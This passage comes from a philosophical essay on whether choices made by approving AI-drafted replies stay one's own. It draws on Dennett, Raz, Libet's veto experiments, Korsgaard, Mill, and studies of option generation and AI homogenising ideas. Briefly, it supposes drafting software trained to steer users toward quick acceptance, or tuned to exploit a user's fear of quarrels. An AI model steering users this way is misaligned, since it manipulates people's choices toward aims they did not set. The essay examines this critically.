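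By the end of the essay, Dennett concludes that the generator does not need real chance. A computer's random number generator is completely deterministic, and it works because its output has no pattern. He supposes that what occurs to him might depend on the position of the planets or on his breakfast, and finds that the model would work just as well.

If something as incidental as breakfast can do the job of Dennett's generator of considerations, an AI might be able to do it too. Dennett mentions that someone might draw Jones's attention to G, but only as an exception to his claim that nobody could predict whether it would occur to her. Suppose a friend mentions G before she telephones. Jones sees that it matters, weighs it against the other considerations and goes to Chicago. She has done the same selecting and weighing as if G had occurred to her unprompted. It's hard to believe that the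 decision is any less hers, and a chatbot could have mentioned G just as well as the friend.

But this only covers an AI that supplies considerations. The draft in Version A gives Mara both a reason and the conclusion to draw from it, so much of the weighing is done before she sees it. For the draft to serve only as the generator, she would have to treat it as one more consideration, ask herself what counts against selling, and decide for herself when she had thought enough. She can do this in Version A, but the draft doesn't require her to.

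### A generator with an aim

The AI also differs from Dennett's generator because it has an objective. Developers train models towards some goal, such as producing replies that users will accept, whereas the position of the planets is not aimed at getting Jones to Chicago.

Suppose Mara has a hundred possible replies to her brother and, after careful thought, would approve any of forty of them. Some of the forty accept his offer, and others ask for time or more money. If software shows her the replies in random order and she sends the first one she approves, each of the forty is equally likely to be sent. Suppose instead that the developers have trained the software to finish conversations quickly, so it always shows her an acceptance first. Her values rule out the same sixty replies in both cases, so she contributes no less with the second program, but an objective she did not set determines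 which of the forty she sends.

This may not matter much in a single decision, but it matters over many, because the objective pushes her the same way every time, while chance pushes her in no particular direction. She could approve each reply sincerely and still become a person who settles quickly.

But an aim is not enough to make the decision someone else's. The friend who mentions G may badly want Jones to move to Chicago. The generator in a person's head is not entirely aimless either, since Dennett says that a moral education, or just talking with other people, can change which considerations are likely to occur to them. It seems to matter more whose aim it is and whether the person can take it into account. Jones can discount what her friend says if she knows what the friend is hoping for, but Mara can't easily do the same if she has no idea what the developers rewarded.

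According to Burra, Raz draws a related distinction between intentional interference and natural conditions. He holds that two people can face identical choices, yet only the one whose choices somebody intentionally interfered with has suffered an invasion of autonomy. Raz has coercion and manipulation in mind, so this does not apply to every suggestion. It would apply if a company tuned its drafts to exploit Mara's fear of quarrels. It is unclear how to classify an AI that has learned to favour proposals that get accepted without anyone intending it to, because it falls somewhere between a manipulator and a natural condition.

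Work on *nudges*, which steer people's choices without coercion by changing the circumstances in which they choose, gives a further reason why the aim matters. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) distinguishes *sovereignty*, which is having the final say, from *non-alienation*, which is having a life that fits one's deep commitments. He argues that a nudge can leave both in place and still damage autonomy by cutting the connection between them. He compares this to knowledge, which on some accounts requires a belief to be not only true but true in the right way.

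If Mara selects from a random generator's results and they keep suiting her, her selection must be the reason, since the generator has no information about her. An AI trained to predict what she would like can produce replies that suit her just as well without her help. She would still have the final say, but that may not be why the replies suit her. So we can't infer from a run of suitable AI replies that she has been choosing them.

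### Being part author of a life

Raz's view of autonomy is more moderate than strict origination. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes the autonomous person as "part author of his own life", a phrase that Burra quotes. Raz primarily judges a life and how it came to be lived. People shape their lives through successive decisions, and they need not have invented the options. Enoch stresses "part" because circumstances nobody controls shape every life, but he still distinguishes a part author from someone who is merely the protagonist.

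Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, lists three conditions for an autonomous life: the capacity for autonomy, an adequate number of significant options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. When these conditions hold, one can reasonably ask a person, "What have you made of your life?" Raz illustrates inadequate options with a man in a pit who can choose only among trivial things, and a hounded woman who can think only of staying alive. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that a good range of options requires considerably more than people usually suppose.

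On this view, Version A can be an ordinary part of an autonomous life. Mara has known her brother and the house for decades. If she reads the draft, understands what selling would mean for the two of them and approves it, she has shaped her life, even though he made the offer and the AI wrote the reply. Having only one draft matters little if she can reject it and write her own. If rejecting it would leave her brother without any answer, she is worse off, but a single choice between poor options does not put her in the pit.

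On Dennett's model, Version B is an improvement because it gives her drafts to select from. But the AI chose all three drafts. None of them proposes that she and her brother keep the house and rent it out, and if that would have appealed to her, seeing these three might make her less likely to think of it. Three drafts that leave out what she cares about don't make the decision more her own than one draft that includes it.

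In Version C she adds that she wants to keep the piano, which neither her brother nor the AI had thought of. If a decision must originate with the person who makes it, this is the only one of the three versions in which any part of the decision is hers. Raz would not require her to originate any of it. On his view, she can be part author of a life that includes the sale even if she adds nothing to the letter.

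Enoch describes someone who raises the subject of holidays only after a good dinner, when their partner is more likely to give in, and he asks us to imagine a relationship in which almost every interaction is like that. Suppose that for ten years the AI drafts every message Mara sends, to her brother, her doctors and her friends, and that she approves nearly all of them immediately. Each approval, taken alone, might be enough to make the message her own. But if she never raises a subject herself or takes a conversation in a direction the drafts hadn't, she has had little part in shaping those ten years.

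## Is the power to say no enough?

In those ten years, Mara contributed nothing to the messages, but she could have rejected any of the drafts. Benjamin Libet, a physiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded from experiments in the 1980s that consciousness has a similar role in our voluntary movements. He thought that unconscious brain processes start the movements, and that consciousness can only stop them or let them go ahead. This veto power later got the nickname "free won't". If Libet was right, and people still own what they do, then perhaps a veto is also enough to make an AI's proposal one's own.

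### Libet's clock

Before a voluntary movement, electrical activity slowly builds up over the top of the head. Neuroscientists call this build-up the *readiness potential*, and it can start more than a second before the movement. Libet wanted to compare its start with the moment when a person first becomes aware of wanting to move. If conscious will starts the movement, the awareness should come no later than the brain activity.

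*Do We Have Free Will?* describes how Libet timed people's awareness of the wish to move. A spot of light circled a screen once every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand. Participants looked at the centre of the screen and flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it, without planning when. After each flick, they reported where the spot had been when they first noticed the wish. Electrodes meanwhile recorded activity at the scalp and in the muscle. The readiness potential shows up only in averages, so Libet averaged the recordings from 40 flicks, aligning them by the moment the muscle became active. He also tested how well people read the clock by giving them weak electrical pulses on the hand at random times. They placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early.

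Nine people took part, with these average results:

| Milliseconds before the muscle became active | Event |
|---|---|
| 1,050 | The readiness potential began, if participants reported some planning. |
| 550 | The readiness potential began, if they reported none. |
| 200 | Participants said they first noticed the wish to move. |
| 150 | The same report, corrected for the error in reading the clock. |
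| 50 | After this, Libet thought, the rest of the cortex could no longer stop the movement. |

The brain activity came before the reported wish in every participant, so Libet concluded that consciousness does not start the movement. But the wish still came before the movement, so from about 150 to 50 milliseconds beforehand, consciousness could veto what the brain had prepared.

Participants sometimes reported feeling a wish to move and suppressing it. Libet had no recordings of these occasions, because the computer saved brain activity only when the muscle became active. So he ran another experiment, in which people prepared to move at a set time and then stopped themselves 100 to 200 milliseconds before that time. A large readiness potential built up, but no movement followed.

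Libet also considered whether consciousness might have to trigger each act. He rejected this because he saw no evidence for it, and because people complete habitual actions without noticing any wish to perform them. So in Libet's theory consciousness can veto a movement but not approve it, and the movement happens if consciousness does nothing. This matches Version E of Mara's reply, in which the draft goes out after an hour unless she stops it, rather than Version A, in which nothing goes out until she clicks.

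### Where does the veto come from?

If unconscious processes start the movement, they might start the veto too. The psychologist Max Velmans argued that a veto with an unconscious origin would still be the person's own choice. Libet rejected this view because people would then only become aware of a choice their brains had already made, and we don't hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously, such as during an epileptic seizure.

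Libet proposed that the veto may need no unconscious cause. The considerations behind it might develop unconsciously without settling the decision, so a person could still "consciously accept or reject the program offered up" by the preceding brain processes. His main support was that no experiment or theory ruled this out.

Libet's own earlier work makes it hard to believe that a conscious veto could arise without unconscious preparation. He had found that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness of anything. A conscious veto in the last 150 milliseconds before a movement would then need activity that began before the person noticed the wish to move. Libet answered that only the awareness of the veto might need this preparation, while the content of the decision might not. The philosopher Mele, in *Free Will and Science*, points out that if an unconscious origin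 makes the decision to move unfree, it would seem to make the decision to veto unfree as well.

### Testing the veto

Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for such an origin. In each trial, participants saw a coloured circle that meant they should press a key at once, press it after the shortest possible delay, not press it, or choose freely between pressing fast and delaying. They earned money only for fast presses on instruction, which encouraged them to have a press ready every time. Each person completed 560 trials, 160 of which offered a free choice.

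The researchers measured brain activity in the 150 milliseconds before the circle appeared, when participants did not yet know whether they would have a choice. In the 13 people they analysed, preparatory activity was stronger on average before free choices to press fast than before free choices to delay. They found no such difference when the circle dictated the response. They concluded that decisions to hold back may depend on earlier unconscious activity.

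This is weak evidence about vetoes. Participants who "inhibited" still pressed the key, only later, so the study measured delay, not cancellation. The researchers classed the slower half of each person's free responses as delays, so some lapses of attention may have counted as decisions. The difference appeared in two of the three 50-millisecond periods they tested, and they did not correct for multiple tests. Participants also had no reason to prefer one response to the other and were instructed to balance the two. A small fluctuation in the brain could easily tip such a choice without tipping choices people care about.

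An earlier pair of experiments by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller came closer to testing a choice about whether to act. Mele describes them in a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020). Participants heard a tone and then either tapped a key or did nothing, aiming to tap about half the time. Their brain activity in the second before the tone was much the same whether or not they went on to tap.

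In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can stop a movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by the group that built the equipment, describes the experiment as a duel. Ten people could win a point by pressing a button on the floor with one foot while a light was green, but lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a computer to detect coming movements from each player's brain activity and turn the light red when it detected one. Players won about two thirds of trials when the timing was random, but only about one third against the trained computer.

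When the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active, players hardly ever moved. When it came later, they started to move but could sometimes stop before they reached the button. Trials with no movement were hard to interpret, because the computer might have raised a false alarm. So the researchers looked for a second sign of preparation, a change in certain brain rhythms, and found it in the trials with no movement but not in trials with random red lights. The players had therefore probably cancelled at least some movements they had already begun to prepare.

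This supports Libet's assumption that people can stop a movement after the readiness potential has begun. But the red light told the players to stop, so none of them decided to veto on their own initiative. The result doesn't show that a decision to veto is conscious, let alone uncaused. It also puts the last chance to stop at 200 milliseconds before the movement, which is when Libet's participants first reported a wish to move. Taken literally, that would leave no time to veto the movement after becoming aware of the wish. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the players needed time to see the light, and someone stopping on their own initiative wouldn't. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* reports that an earlier experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the movement.

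The Berlin group advised against letting a brain-computer interface trigger any critical action based on an early prediction of a movement. Acting on the prediction saves time, but it takes away the user's chance to reconsider. The Neuralink participant who thought "I love you" could still reconsider before confirming the phrase.

### Is there anything to veto yet?

Libet's theory assumes that the readiness potential shows the brain preparing a particular movement. Many researchers now doubt this. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that most of the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations in brain activity. In their model, if a person has agreed to move at some point but has no reason to choose one moment over another, they move when the fluctuations happen to cross a threshold.

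The slow build-up then comes largely from how researchers average their recordings. If we take only the moments when a randomly wobbling line crossed a certain height, and average what it did just before each crossing, the average will climb smoothly towards that height, even if nothing in any single recording marks the start of a climb.

*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) gives the model in a simple form. Over a short time *dt*, the level of activity *x* changes by (*I* − *kx*)*dt* plus random noise. The constant *I* is a steady upward push, and *k* sets the strength of a leak that pulls *x* down harder the higher it gets. With the published values, *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, the activity would settle at *I*/*k* = 0.22 if there were no noise. The threshold for moving is 0.298, so a movement requires a run of upward noise as well as the push.

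Schurger's group tested the model by interrupting people with a click that told them to press a button immediately. As predicted, the fastest responses came mainly when the activity was already close to the threshold. On this account, people decide to move only in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before moving, and there is no finished plan to reject before then. This undermines the premise that led Libet to limit consciousness to a veto.

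The readiness potential may also be missing from choices that matter. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. Sometimes a donation depended on the choice, and sometimes the choice made no difference. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, the signal that Libet found in arbitrary choices did not appear in the more deliberate ones. If so, his results may not apply to decisions like selling half a house, even if he interpreted the wrist movements correctly.

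Gavenas and colleagues examined the link between the readiness potential and awareness. Their participants waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they liked. If they heard a tone first, they had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to move. Some earlier studies had found a readiness potential before the tone only when people reported that they had been preparing. But in at least one of those studies, participants who were already preparing had to press when they heard the tone, so a press could have been either a response to the tone or a movement they were too late to stop.

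The new experiment separated out the presses that people failed to stop, which came after a clear readiness potential. In the remaining trials, brain activity before the tone was the same whether or not people said they had been preparing, and the data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The results came from 20 participants.

In the best-fitting model, the activity fluctuates randomly, and people base their answer on whether it rises or falls just *after* the tone. Asking people "Were you already preparing?" might then partly produce the answer they give. Another signal, a drop in lower-frequency beta waves over the motor cortex, did seem to go with reports of preparing, although the statistical support was mixed.

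The readiness potential may still be relevant to movement. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, people received feedback on the size of their readiness potential after each movement and tried to make it as small as possible. The paper found no evidence that anyone could do this while still moving voluntarily. That would make sense whether the signal shows unconscious preparation or noise, since people can't control either.

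### Wanting to move and deciding to move

Libet calls what his participants noticed an urge, a wish, an intention or a decision. Mele thinks these differences are crucial. People often have an urge to do something and decide against it. The early brain activity might produce only an urge, after which the person decides whether to act on it. Because Libet's vetoes were not recorded, nobody knows how often the same early activity occurred without a movement following.

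Mele also doubts that the participants in Libet's veto experiment vetoed an intention. They knew from the start that they were not going to move at the set time, and a person can't intend both to move at a given moment and not to move then. Yet the early part of their readiness potentials resembled that of people who did move, so in both groups it may reflect an urge, or just imagining the movement. Reaction times also suggest that the early part doesn't reflect an intention. In one study, people watching a Libet clock began to move on average 231 milliseconds after a signal to press a button, including the time they took to notice the signal. If an intention needs less than a quarter of a second to produce a movement, it is unlikely to have formed 550 milliseconds before the movement.

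Mele defines deciding as a brief mental act of "executive assent to a first-person plan of action". Someone who approves a draft can meet this definition, because it doesn't require the decider to have drawn up the plan. When Mara reads the AI's acceptance and assents to it as a plan for what she herself will do, she decides to sell, which is more than declining to use a veto.

But Mele also believes that people make decisions only when they are at least partly uncertain what to do. In his example, Al unlocks his office every morning. He intends to unlock the door, but he doesn't decide to, because he isn't uncertain about it. If he heard a fight inside, he would have to decide whether to unlock it. Similarly, someone who approves the fortieth routine draft of the day clicks intentionally, but she may not have made any decision that could be her own.

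### When a machine can break the chain

A veto breaks the link between wanting to move and moving. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, broke that link from outside. They worked with a 27-year-old man who could not move his hands after a spinal cord injury. An implant with 96 electrodes detected when he tried to close his hand, and a stimulator then made his forearm muscles close it around a ball. A tone followed 300 milliseconds later.

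In different trials, the researchers made his hand close when he had not tried to close it, detected his attempt but left the hand still, or left out the tone. After each trial he used a fast clock like Libet's to report when he had formed the intention to close his hand, when it had moved or when the tone had sounded.

When all three events occurred, he placed the intention 71 milliseconds before the movement. When his hand moved without an intention, he placed the movement about 170 milliseconds later than usual. When he tried to move and the hand stayed still, he placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier. So the intention and the movement seemed closer together in time when the intention led to the movement. On average, activity in his motor cortex rose at about the moment he said he had formed the intention, give or take 120 milliseconds. Earlier studies found that neurons in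 other frontal areas become active 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before that moment.

This is another reason to be careful with Libet's times. The 200-millisecond shift depended on what happened after the intention, and it is as long as the whole interval Libet found between the reported wish and the movement. However, the study had only one participant, an experienced user of the implant who generally judged his movements to be about half a second earlier than they were. It also measured when events seemed to happen, not whether he felt they were his own.

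The conditions also illustrate that a veto can prevent a movement but can't change whose idea it was. When the researchers kept the man's hand still, they prevented the movement but did not change his intention. When they closed his hand for him, they produced a movement he had not intended. Even if he could have stopped that movement but let it happen, it would still have been the researchers' idea.

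### From milliseconds to minutes

Mara has far more time than Libet's participants, since one minute is 600 times as long as his window for a veto. She can reread the draft, find out what similar houses cost and ask a friend. Whatever neuroscientists conclude about wrist movements, they have given no reason to doubt that she can consciously reject a draft for good reasons.

Even with more time, a veto only decides whether something happens, not what it is. This was easy to overlook in Libet's laboratory because his participants had agreed to flick their wrists before they began. If they suppressed one urge, they waited for the next and made the same movement. The duel had the same limit, because its computer predicted when and whether people would move, but not what they would do, as Lavazza notes in *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016).

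Mara's reply leaves much more open. Suppose she and a neighbour, Tom, each receive a draft that accepts €200,000 for a half share in a house. Writing for themselves, Mara would have asked for €230,000, while Tom would happily have taken €150,000. Both can live with €200,000, so neither stops the draft, and the same letter goes out for both. A reader can tell from the letters that each of them found the price tolerable, but not that they wanted different prices.

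Repeated vetoes give somewhat more control, as with the refresh button on Mark's menu. Suppose one in fifty drafts includes a request for €230,000. Mara would have to go through fifty drafts on average to find one, and would have only about an 18 per cent chance of finding one in the first ten. If the model never writes such a draft, she can't get one by rejecting others.

A veto comes closer to being enough when there are only two possibilities. If Mara's brother will pay €200,000 or nothing, and she cares only about whether to sell, being able to block the sale lets her decide almost everything that matters to her. The more ways she could answer him, the more of the decision a veto leaves to the AI.

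### A proposal from outside

The brain's proposals also differ from an AI's in where they come from. Reimer (2022), in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, objects that Libet treats a person as a driver in her own body who can only brake. In Reimer's example, someone about to throw a banana peel into a bin notices that the bin has no bag and stops. That person has changed their mind rather than intervened against their brain, and their intention to throw has become an intention to hold still. The processes that prepared the throw belonged to the person just as much as the ones that stopped it.

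If Reimer is right, Libet's findings are much less threatening. Even if a movement begins unconsciously, it begins in the person who makes it, and her habits, memories and concerns can influence it before she is aware of it. Velmans's reply to Libet relies on the same idea.

That defence doesn't apply to an AI's draft. Reimer thinks the picture of a driver who can only brake is wrong about people and their brains, but it is fairly accurate for Mara and the software in Version E, because the model is separate from her. She may stop the draft without ever having had an intention of her own to change. She has better reasons and more time than Libet's participants had, but they were stopping something that had started in them.

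Her position would be closer to theirs if she had told the AI to accept the offer and it had then written the letter. She would already have decided the "what", and she could use her veto to make sure the letter carried out her decision.

### If a veto is all one has

Libet thought we may hold people responsible for their acts but not their urges, because they can consciously stop their acts. This is a plausible argument for accountability. If Mara sees that a draft insults her brother and lets it go out, he can fairly blame her even though she didn't write it. But it doesn't follow that the insult expresses what she thinks of him, which attributability requires. Similarly, a film censor can deserve blame for passing a film they had no part in making.

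So the power to say no isn't enough on its own to make a proposal one's own decision. On the endorsement theories it isn't even strictly necessary, since Mara's considered yes was still hers when her faulty implant would have ignored a no. Assenting to the sale for reasons she accepts could make it her decision. She can express that assent by clicking in Version A or by deliberately letting the draft go through in Version E. Assenting in this way takes more than holding a veto, and someone who only checks drafts for anything intolerable isn't doing it.

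By contrast, if Mara stops the acceptance because she wants to keep the house, the refusal is entirely hers, even though the AI wrote what she refused. But *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* notes that doing the right thing sometimes takes a positive action, and then suppressing bad impulses is not enough. Suppose Mara's brother falls ill and none of the AI's drafts offers to visit him. She can reject the cheerful message about the weather and the one that asks about the money, but if she can only veto, she can't tell him that she is coming.

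## What is lost when the AI thinks of the options?

When Mara's brother fell ill, none of the AI's drafts offered to visit him, and reading them more carefully would not have helped her. The problem arose in generating the options, which drafting software does entirely for the user. Some philosophers think that people make their actions their own by deliberating. If thinking up the options is part of deliberating, then someone who only judges finished drafts gives something up, even when the drafts are good and she judges them well.

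### Making oneself an agent

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that people make themselves into agents by choosing, rather than existing as agents before they choose.

Korsgaard's argument begins with self-consciousness. An animal that feels an impulse to run will usually just run. A person can notice the impulse and ask whether to act on it, and this question divides the person into a part that has the impulse and a part that must decide. Korsgaard's remedy, quoted in Chappell's (2010) *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, is to "pull yourself together by making a choice".

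Suppose Mara wants to sell her half of the house and also wants to keep it. If the stronger wish simply won, she wouldn't have decided anything. To decide, she needs a principle for choosing between the wishes, and she has to regard that principle as representing her. Otherwise it would just be a third force acting on her alongside the two wishes. Korsgaard adds that the principle must be general. If Mara acted on a wish only this once, without treating it as a reason that would hold in similar cases, nothing would distinguish her from whatever wish she had at the time. When she chooses to sell on a general principle, the sale is the act of a unified person. Kane's self-forming actions happen only when a person is torn, but Korsgaard thinks every action unifies the person in this way. Pauer-Studer (2017) notes in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that Korsgaard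 also thinks actions can do this to a greater or lesser degree.

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999) describes Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window tempts him, but before he reaches it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. He agrees to every step but finishes almost nothing he sets out to do. Someone who approves one attractive AI draft after another could spend an afternoon in much the same way.

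Korsgaard describes all deliberate action as the approval of a proposal. In "Kant and the Constitutional Model", a section of her book, she writes: "Inclination presents the proposal; reason decides whether to act on it or not." She takes the model from Plato, who compared the soul to a city. The people ask for what they need, such as roads or doctors. The rulers say yes or no, and the auxiliaries carry out the decision. If reason only answers proposals, then Mara's click, made after consideration, looks like a complete action.

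The comparison with a city also suggests what could go wrong. The people who ask for roads belong to the city. If a foreign contractor wrote all the petitions, the rulers could still judge each one wisely, but they might never learn of the citizens' own needs. A defender of AI drafts could answer that a draft only wakes an inclination in Mara, which then makes its own proposal. That seems right for the inclinations a draft wakes, but the answer doesn't cover those that no draft mentions.

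Korsgaard illustrates defective choice with Harriet, whom she models on a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet is free in every legal and psychological sense, but whenever she faces an important decision, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Korsgaard holds that Harriet acts autonomously, because nobody makes her obey, but badly, because she lets a law outside herself govern her. This complaint applies because Harriet lets Emma decide for her. It would not apply if Emma had only listed the eligible men and left Harriet to weigh them. So Korsgaard's argument requires a person to evaluate options by a principle of her own, and perhaps to consider her own inclinations, but it doesn't require her to think of the options.

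Even so, it may demand too much. In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, Garnett recalls an example of Frankfurt's. A mother concludes that she has better reasons to give her child up for adoption than to keep it. When the time comes to sign the papers, she can't do it, and she commits herself to keeping the child. She has not changed her mind about the reasons, and she has no view about what other mothers should do. Garnett asks why we must deny that she is an agent. Few decisions seem more a person's own, though all she did was refuse to sign a document.

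### Finding the words

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor also thinks that evaluating makes us who we are. In "What is Human Agency?" he distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. In one, we weigh desires by how much we want their objects, as when choosing a pastry. In the other, we judge the desires themselves as worthy or base, as when someone refuses to act out of spite. He calls the second kind *strong evaluation* and holds that without it we would not be persons in the full sense.

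Kristinsson (2007) objects in *Authenticity, Identity, and Fidelity to Self* that even a thorough conformist can engage in strong evaluation. They might sincerely regard obedience as admirable, and explain why in the same moral vocabulary others use to praise independence. Someone who approves every draft might likewise believe that deferring to a better-informed system is the modest thing to do. So strong evaluation does not guarantee that a person's choices are independent.

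Taylor also describes being true to oneself as being true to something that "only I can articulate and discover", and he thinks that a person partly defines herself by articulating it. On this view, Mara partly forms her attitude to the sale by putting it into words. She will feel differently about the sale if she calls it generous than if she calls it giving in. The AI's draft describes it as letting her brother have the house. By choosing those words, the AI has already done some of the evaluating, so Mara can't hand over the drafting and keep all the evaluating for herself. She can still try out other words, though a fluent draft gives her little reason to.

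John Stuart Mill goes furthest towards requiring people to think of their own options. In *On Liberty* (1859) he warns that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life has "no need of any other faculty than the ape-like one of imitation". Someone who chooses his own plan uses all his faculties, including those needed to gather materials for a decision as well as those needed to make it. Mill thinks these powers, like muscles, grow stronger only with use.

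Mill's reason is about what people become over the years. He admits that someone might reach a good path without using any of these faculties, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. Approving one letter does not harm Mara's faculties, though approving letters for ten years might. Even then, she may have neglected her faculties without losing them, a distinction Kristinsson makes about conformists.

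### Where options come from

Psychologists have found that people are not very good at thinking of options. In the early 1980s Charles Gettys ran a research programme at the University of Oklahoma on what he called *act generation*, thinking of possible actions for a decision-maker to consider. According to *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a report from the programme, students working on realistic problems rarely came up with all the actions worth considering. Several experiments repeated this result. Substantial payments improved neither the number nor the quality of the actions, so laziness is probably not the main cause. The group continued this work in *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987).

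But thinking of more options can lead to a worse choice. In *Take the First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed handball players videos of attacks, froze the picture and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players' early ideas were generally better than their later ones, so those who kept going risked replacing a good first answer with a worse one. For someone with experience, the order in which ideas come to mind is a clue to their quality. Mara has a lifetime of experience with her brother. If she reads the AI's draft before she has thought about his offer, she may never learn what her first idea would have been.

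Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, suggest how good ideas come to mind quickly. They distinguish an action's value in the present situation, which takes effort to work out, from its *cached* value, a rough average of how good it has been in the past. They propose that cached value determines which few options a person thinks of, and that the person then compares only those by their value in the present situation.

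The first test of the idea was a simulation with 1,000 possible actions. Evaluating an action took one unit of time, performing it took 25, and each agent had 1,025 units. An agent that evaluated every action could pick the best one but had time to act only once, while an agent that relied only on cached values from past experience could act 41 times but often chose badly. When past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the best-performing agents evaluated only 2 to 12 actions.

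They then ran nine experiments with 3,972 participants in total. In the first, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every dish they had thought of and rated each one. The analysis of this experiment covered 185 people.

| | Above the midpoint of the scale | Below the midpoint |
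|---|---|---|
| How much they generally liked the dish | 66% | 13% |
| How well it suited the doctor's restrictions | 49% | 33% |

General liking was about three times as strong a predictor of which dishes came to mind as suitability was. The researchers deliberately chose an odd situation where liking and suitability, which usually agree, would differ, and they relied on people's memory of what they had considered. Still, the result suggests that a person's own list of options reflects a good deal of what has gone well for her before, including preferences she might not mention if asked.

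Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) argue in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that the options people generate already carry an "evaluative load". For example, nobody who wonders what to do this afternoon starts by considering buying seven cans of tomatoes and then considers buying eight. If this is right, people don't fully separate generating options from evaluating them. An AI that supplies the options therefore also does the first round of evaluation, and it bases this on its training rather than on the person's past.

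### The reply that is not on the menu

In Version B, the AI offers Mara three drafts. Suppose she wants her brother to be able to live in the house, wants money for her care, and wants to keep spending her summers there. If she thought hard about how much each matters, she would give them 4, 3 and 3 points. The last row of the table is a reply that the AI did not write.

| Reply | Brother lives there | Money for care | Summers | Total |
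|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept €200,000 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask for more time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sell half of her share for €100,000 and keep a room | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Mara reads the three drafts carefully and accepts the best one, which earns her 7 points. She can't do better, because none of the drafts is worth more. Suppose instead that she had seen all four replies but was tired, so she ruled out the two worst and tossed a coin between the others. She would get 8 points on average, more than her careful choice from the three drafts earned.

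Asking for more time could help her, but only if she used it to think of options beyond the drafts. Nothing in the drafts would prompt her to do that, because one worth 7 points looks good beside others worth 3 and 4. This can happen even if the AI left nothing out on purpose.

A decision can be worse and still be just as much her own, since people own many choices that more thought would have improved. When Mara accepts, she puts her brother's home and her own care ahead of keeping her share, and the letter expresses that. But her wish to spend her summers there has no influence on the outcome. No draft lets her act on it without turning her brother down, and she may not notice she is giving it up.

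If she had written down her three aims before opening the drafts, she would have noticed that accepting did nothing for one of those aims. Siebert and Keeney (2015) tested this kind of remedy in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* and found that people produced more and better options when they used their objectives as prompts. Some people say they also learn what they want by rejecting a bad draft, but this doesn't help when the draft seems good enough to accept.

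### Narrower ideas and borrowed beliefs

Mara's missing reply is invented, but several experiments have tested how AI suggestions affect the range of ideas real people produce. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

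AI suggestions can also narrow people's choices in a particular direction. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions as they typed. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They could have ignored every suggestion, and presumably each one they accepted seemed good enough at the time.

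*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,100 participants on whether the effects of a model's help outlast the help. One tested how well people produce many different ideas, and the other how well they find the single right answer. Some participants worked with a model that gave answers, others with a model that coached them, and a control group had no help. Then everyone worked alone. The help could improve results while it lasted, but the researchers found signs that it hindered people afterwards. That gives Mill's comparison with muscles some support, though the final test came soon after the assisted rounds and can't show what happens over ten years.

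The participants in these experiments worked on stories, essays and puzzles, not decisions about their own lives. Someone replying to her brother about the family house has more reason than they did to resist a bland suggestion, because she has to live with the result.

When an AI supplies the ideas, it may also change the person's beliefs. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set out three conditions for *belief offloading*: a person comes to hold a belief at least partly because of what an AI produced, she acts on it, and it continues to guide her later thoughts and actions. In one of their examples, someone asks an AI to help word a complaint to a partner. The AI improves the wording but also suggests that the partner has been inconsiderate. The person starts an argument on that basis, and the belief continues to shape how she sees the relationship.

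Guingrich and colleagues present a theory without data, and their first condition is so broad that anyone who changes her mind after reading a good book meets it. They try to set AI apart by saying that it generates and frames claims instead of passing on beliefs held elsewhere, but a thoughtful friend generates and frames claims too.

Another of their examples illustrates the problem better. A newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and slowly comes to identify with a "posh" crowd, although their own values would have led them to the cheaper Aldi. In a second version, the newcomer asks for a shop with good prices and good quality. The AI describes the advantages and drawbacks of both shops, and the newcomer picks Aldi. The AI finds the options in both versions, but in the second the newcomer starts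 with their own standards and has two shops to compare.

### The case for borrowed options

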